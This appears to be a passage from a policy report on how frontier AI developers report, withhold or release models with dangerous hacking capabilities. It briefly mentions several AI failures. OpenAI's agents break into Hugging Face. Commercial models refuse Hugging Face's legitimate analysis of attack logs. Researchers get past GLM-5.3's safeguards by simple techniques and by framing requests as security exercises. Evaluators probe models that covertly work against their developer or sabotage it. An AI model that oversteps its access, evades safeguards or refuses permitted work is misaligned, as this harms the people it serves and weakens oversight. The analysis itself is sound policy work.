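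Companies can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time they place a model on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The code lists cyber offence among the risks to assess and specifically mentions making attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers the case that the American laws seem to miss.

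The public may learn less in Europe than in California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU requires developers to disclose directly to regulators. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights is a serious security breach, so signatories must report it even if nobody is hurt.

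| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Model shared with partners | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Report to the AI Office if supplied in the EU |
| Model used only by staff | Confidential summary, usually every three months | Confidential summary, usually every three months | Usually nothing |
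| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One model under all three laws

Suppose an American company with revenue of $20 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Staff start using it on 1 February 2027. On 15 February, testers find that it can write exploits for previously unknown software flaws. On 15 March the company lets 50 partners, five of them in the EU, use the model to check their own software. It never offers the model to anyone else.

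The discovery on 15 February does not trigger a report to either state, because a newly found ability does not count as an incident. If the company sent its last quarterly summaries on 31 January, the next are not due until the end of April. Even then, the company could argue that attacks directed by people fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

On 15 March the company must publish a transparency report in both states and give the AI Office a fuller report. The public therefore learns about the model a month after the discovery, though the company might redact or omit the hacking details. If it ignored the rules, it could be fined up to $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

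If the company shared the model only with American partners, it would probably not have to report anything to the AI Office. If it asked those partners mainly to evaluate the model, it might avoid the transparency reports too. If only its staff used the model, two state offices would receive confidential summaries, and the public might never learn that the model existed.

### Voluntary reports to governments and other companies

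Governments often learn more from voluntary testing than from these laws. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, but only with the developer's agreement.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training and share the results of safety tests, whether or not they planned a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His own order of 2 June 2026 brought back federal review of powerful models before release, but made it voluntary. PPC Land, a news site, called the return to federal review "a full circle". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

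A review tied to wider release may never happen for a model that stays internal. The June order against Fable 5 also gave developers a reason to be wary, but they still volunteer important findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

Companies also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A warning about a capability could prompt another company to test its own models for it. But a developer has a commercial reason not to tell rivals what its next model can do, and the public cannot see how much the members share.

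### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control:

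1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models. But companies report to their own boards, and the two-page text creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. He also said that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms the same way.

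### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside an AI company but are employed by another organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such outsiders also cannot see whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses.

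Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Assessors can read the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants these assessors to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company.

METR published the first results in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have checked this.

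Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and identify which findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore cannot fully judge whether METR's conclusions were right.

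OpenAI's programme began more cautiously. In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed |
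| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

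NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list, which an employee with a complaint about management might not want. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

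Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. If an internal model became unusually good at hacking, the assessors might learn of it, but telling the public is not the main job of any of them.

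### Proposals to report the capability itself

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed earlier warnings before these laws existed, adapting the system for reporting software flaws. Whoever discovers a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would judge its urgency and alert the agencies and companies best placed to prepare. In the example above, the company would have reported its model's exploits in mid-February, before any partner had access. Power companies, for instance, could have used the warning to fix their most exposed systems first.

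*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share safety-critical information with other companies and civil society as well as government. A competitor could use this information to improve its own safeguards, and an independent expert could challenge the developer's interpretation. The more recipients there are, the more the developer has to limit what each one sees.

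Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) focused on internal deployment and found that it had almost no governance. It warned of sabotage by misaligned models and of companies gaining great power unnoticed. It looked to other safety-critical industries, where rules can apply long before a product goes on sale. California has taken a modest step in this direction by requiring companies to send the state confidential summaries of the risks they have assessed.

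### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block the release of dangerous models, which reporting alone does not allow. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences |
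| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would have given the government a legal way to stop Fable 5 before customers depended on it. But a company could avoid that check by keeping a model internal. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to find a danger while a model is still internal. The draft act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

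### Leaks, paperwork and spies

A government file on what unreleased models can do would be a valuable target for spies, who could use it to decide which company to steal from and which abilities to pursue. Developers can reduce this danger by describing an ability in their reports without the method behind it. Both state laws also restrict which officials can read the internal-use summaries. A short, vague report is safer if it leaks, but it gives officials less help in deciding what to protect.

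The burden of reporting is a weaker objection for the largest companies, which already assess their models and write system cards. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties. Overlapping deadlines could still distract engineers in the first days after a break-in, when they should be containing the damage. Both states can let companies follow an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, though New York would still ask for copies of the reports.

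The hardest problem is that a government may want to use the capability a developer reports to it. The National Security Agency, an early user of Mythos Preview, spies on foreign computers, so it has a reason to delay warnings about software flaws and weak cryptography. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether agencies may keep a software flaw secret, but it was designed for individual flaws, and a model can find thousands.

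The state laws offer little protection against this. Both exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A developer could reduce the danger by also reporting to an agency whose only job is defence, or to an allied government. Either report would make it harder for one agency to suppress a warning, but would also give spies another place to steal it from.

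## How much a delay protects: head start, substitutes and repair

The main argument for withholding a dangerous model is that it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get something comparable. How much that time is worth depends on four quantities:

- how long attackers need to get a comparable model
- how quickly defenders repair the flaws they know about
- how many people would misuse the model if anyone could use it, but cannot get one like it elsewhere
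- what legitimate users lose while they wait.

### How long attackers have to wait

Attackers can steal a model, train their own, distil a hosted one or get past its filters. Outsiders seldom see any of this, but they can compare open-weight models with older closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares scores for general ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives results from three new simulated attacks.

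| Date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Ability tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to September 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months | Hacking (AISI) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | Hacking (AISI) |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking (Epoch AI) |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | General (Raschka) |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | Hacking (AISI) |

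The methods differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to trail further in hacking than in general ability, so the defenders' head start is probably longer than the general-ability figure.

Mythos Preview's head start was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". Z.ai is only one developer, but attackers need only one comparable model.

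Some attackers can't use a model as soon as it is released because they lack the hardware to run it. The makers of Kimi K3 recommend running it on at least 64 AI chips, which few criminals own. By contrast, jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, day and night.

There is much less evidence about who would newly misuse a model, or what legitimate users lose. One example of such a loss came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often legitimate users are refused in this way.

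### A mathematical model of withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines these quantities in a mathematical model. A developer has finished a dual-use AI model, and Commey asks which release policy would be best for society. Three classes of actor might use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes while the developer restricts access.
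- Opportunistic adversaries have few other routes and become more numerous as access gets easier.
- Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software.

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights at once, either with safeguards or with hardly any.

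While the developer restricts access, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ. The chance that it has one after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits for a substitute of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the sophisticated adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights would raise both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. The increase for opportunistic adversaries would be almost 100 points, because almost none of them would otherwise have a substitute.

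If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction therefore gives those adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Commey stresses that this does not make release the better policy. That depends on total welfare:

welfare = discounted sum over time of (benefits − harm) − irreversible loss

The discount makes later years count for less. Harm has two parts. One is opportunistic misuse, and the other grows disproportionately as the gap widens between the capabilities of sophisticated adversaries and those of defenders. Defenders' capability depends on how useful the model is to each defender and how many kinds of software they cover together. The irreversible loss applies mainly to policies that publish the model's weights.

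In a simpler version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives a threshold for the adversaries' rate. Above it, publishing the weights beats controlled access:

threshold = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. The ratio θ is the amount by which publication would be worse than control if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm those adversaries would do with permanent access. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so publication is better when sophisticated adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, publication is better only when they need less than about 8.6 months on average. When opportunistic misuse is severe enough, θ exceeds 1 and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

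A defender-first window works only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. For a window of τ years, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ, and adversaries find a substitute at rate λ. With Commey's values of 2.5 and 0.95 per year, a six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a two-week window 9%. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries would sometimes find a substitute before defenders deployed protection.

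At Commey's starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, just ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. Commey chose the values for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the input ranges and in 32% when Commey widened them.

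Commey's analysis is more useful for showing what a developer has to establish than for choosing a policy. It relies on the assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but GLM-5.3 became available to both on the same day. When most substitutes arrive like that, restriction delays both groups about equally, and the result depends more on which group can put the substitute to use first. The analysis also leaves out leaks from selected defenders, although outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

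### A worked example

Suppose that defenders know about 1,000 flaws when their head start begins. The other figures are:

- **Head start:** 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, assuming that the lag stays the same.
- **Fast repair (assumed):** each month, maintainers fix 50% of the flaws still open.
- **Slow repair (assumed):** each month, maintainers fix 5% of the flaws still open.

The number of flaws is also an assumption, but it does not affect the percentages. The share still open when the head start ends is:

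(1 − monthly repair rate)^(months of head start)

With fast repair, the share of flaws still open is 0.5^6.5, or about 1%, so attackers would find 11 of the 1,000 flaws still open. With slow repair, the share is 0.95^6.5, or about 72%, and they would find 716.

A company that repairs its own product might manage the fast rate. The slow rate is closer to the results of Glasswing's open-source scan. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, though Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently.

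The next table varies only the head start. Three months is close to Raschka's figure for general ability, and 12 months is the upper end of Anthropic's June estimate.

| Head start | Still open with fast repair | Still open with slow repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 86% |
| 6.5 months | 1% | 72% |
| 12 months | Under 0.1% | 54% |

At the slow repair rate of 5% a month, more than half the flaws are still open after a year. Doubling that rate to 10% would leave 50% open after a head start of 6.5 months, about the same as keeping the slow rate and doubling the head start to 13 months. Developers cannot delay their rivals, but they can pay for more people to check and repair flaws.

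The example makes withholding look more effective than it would be in two ways. It assumes that maintainers hear about every flaw on the first day. If checking and reporting took two months, 79% of flaws would still be open under slow repair. It also counts a flaw as fixed before users have installed the update. On the other hand, an open flaw does not always lead to an attack, because attackers still have to find it, build an exploit and reach a computer that has it.

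### When a delay protects little

A rival can end the head start at any time. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Commey's formula, with illustrative rates, gives the partners about a 9% chance of protecting their systems in that time. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the model's remaining safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Epoch AI researchers also met no refusals when they asked GLM-5.3 to build exploits and described the work as a security exercise.

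Some observers were too quick to declare the head start over. On 26 June Uren (2026) argued that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos "moot". GLM-5.2 had just come out, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it matched leading US models in two companies' security tests. But CAISI, the US government's testing body, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and AISI placed it level with models from November and February. Cheap models could already find many flaws, as the debate over Mythos Preview had shown, but withholding still had some value in June because it denied attackers a model that was much better at building exploits.

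Well-resourced attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a state-sponsored group used Claude, a hosted model with safeguards. Commey shows that if a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model makes sense only when the misuse and irreversible loss it avoids outweigh what defenders and other users give up.

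However, a hosted model is an imperfect substitute because its developer can watch the attackers and close their accounts, as Anthropic did. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back, but that a private model could help them with every stage of a break-in. Such a model is also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

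Withholding a model also achieves little if defenders find flaws faster but do not fix them faster. They would then mainly gain a longer list of unfixed flaws, which attackers would have reason to steal.

Even a prompt repair can help attackers work out the flaw, because open-source projects usually publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For each of six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours.

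But the experiment cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, and the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about as much and failed. Keeping source code secret is not a complete defence. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built complete exploits from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

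Defenders have a reason to finish repairs before the head start ends, because attackers may act soon after a fix is released. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* describes automated probes arriving within ten minutes of a fix going public. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues warn that this may not be fast enough. Users who install a fix during the head start are protected from attackers who later use cheap models to analyze it.

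### When a delay protects most

The argument for withholding is strongest when attackers have no good substitute, a few suppliers can repair most of the affected software, and users receive updates automatically. Firefox came close to meeting these conditions in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month after getting Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own releases and updates most users automatically.

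Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why finding and fixing flaws could have a lasting effect. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, and defenders have had too much code to check thoroughly. If defenders can check all of it, they may find most of the flaws that attackers would otherwise use. This works best for old code that changes slowly, because new code brings new flaws. The protection is also limited, since GLM-5.3 could still attack Firefox later, in the autumn.

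A delay is also valuable when many people would misuse a model but few could get one another way. In Commey's 2,048 combinations, controlled access was best in 2.5% of those with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% of those with the most.

It is difficult to tell how much harm the delay of Mythos Preview prevented. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had become public in April. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without obvious disaster. But defenders had by then been repairing software for months, so the lack of disaster could have been a result of the head start.

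Lambert (2026) soon revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, which describes an increase in reported hacks and a wave, called "Black October", of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by the view but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The wave is ambiguous evidence too, because defenders searching with AI also produce more disclosures. Lambert does not show that open-weight models caused the hacks.

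### Incentives that bend the estimate

A developer that estimates the head start has a financial interest in the answer, because withholding a model means losing revenue from ordinary customers. This encourages the company to decide that the danger has passed. Anthropic put a model of the same class as Mythos Preview on sale after two months. Commercial pressure could explain the timing, but so could Anthropic's stated reason, that its filters were ready. Anthropic does not seem to have published an estimate of the lost revenue.

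Restriction can also be profitable. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income, usage data and customers' dependence on the developer. A company that keeps these gains while excluded defenders are worse off may restrict access more than society would want. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that cheap open models could be disastrous for the leading closed developers' profit margins. Those developers therefore benefit if customers and governments think open models are dangerous. A company may instead be tempted to publish weights to undercut a competitor, while other people suffer from the misuse.

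A company short of computing power loses fewer sales by withholding a model, because it could not have served everyone anyway. The evidence that a shortage influenced Anthropic is weak. White House officials suspected one in April, but the company denied it. Mythos Preview, the earlier model, cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5 did in June. It may have been expensive to run, or Anthropic may simply have been able to charge more while it had little competition.

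Companies gain publicity from dramatic claims about models that customers cannot try. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* noted that many questions about Mythos Preview remained open because Anthropic had not released it. Outside tests later gave more support to Anthropic's claims about how well the model built exploits than to its claims about how well it found flaws.

Rivals' timing affects both the estimate and the decision. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, a developer that waits loses customers and protects little. But any developer that wants to release can say that somebody else soon will, and a company that acts on this belief may lead others to release too. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai waited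 no longer than two weeks, despite the American companies' caution.
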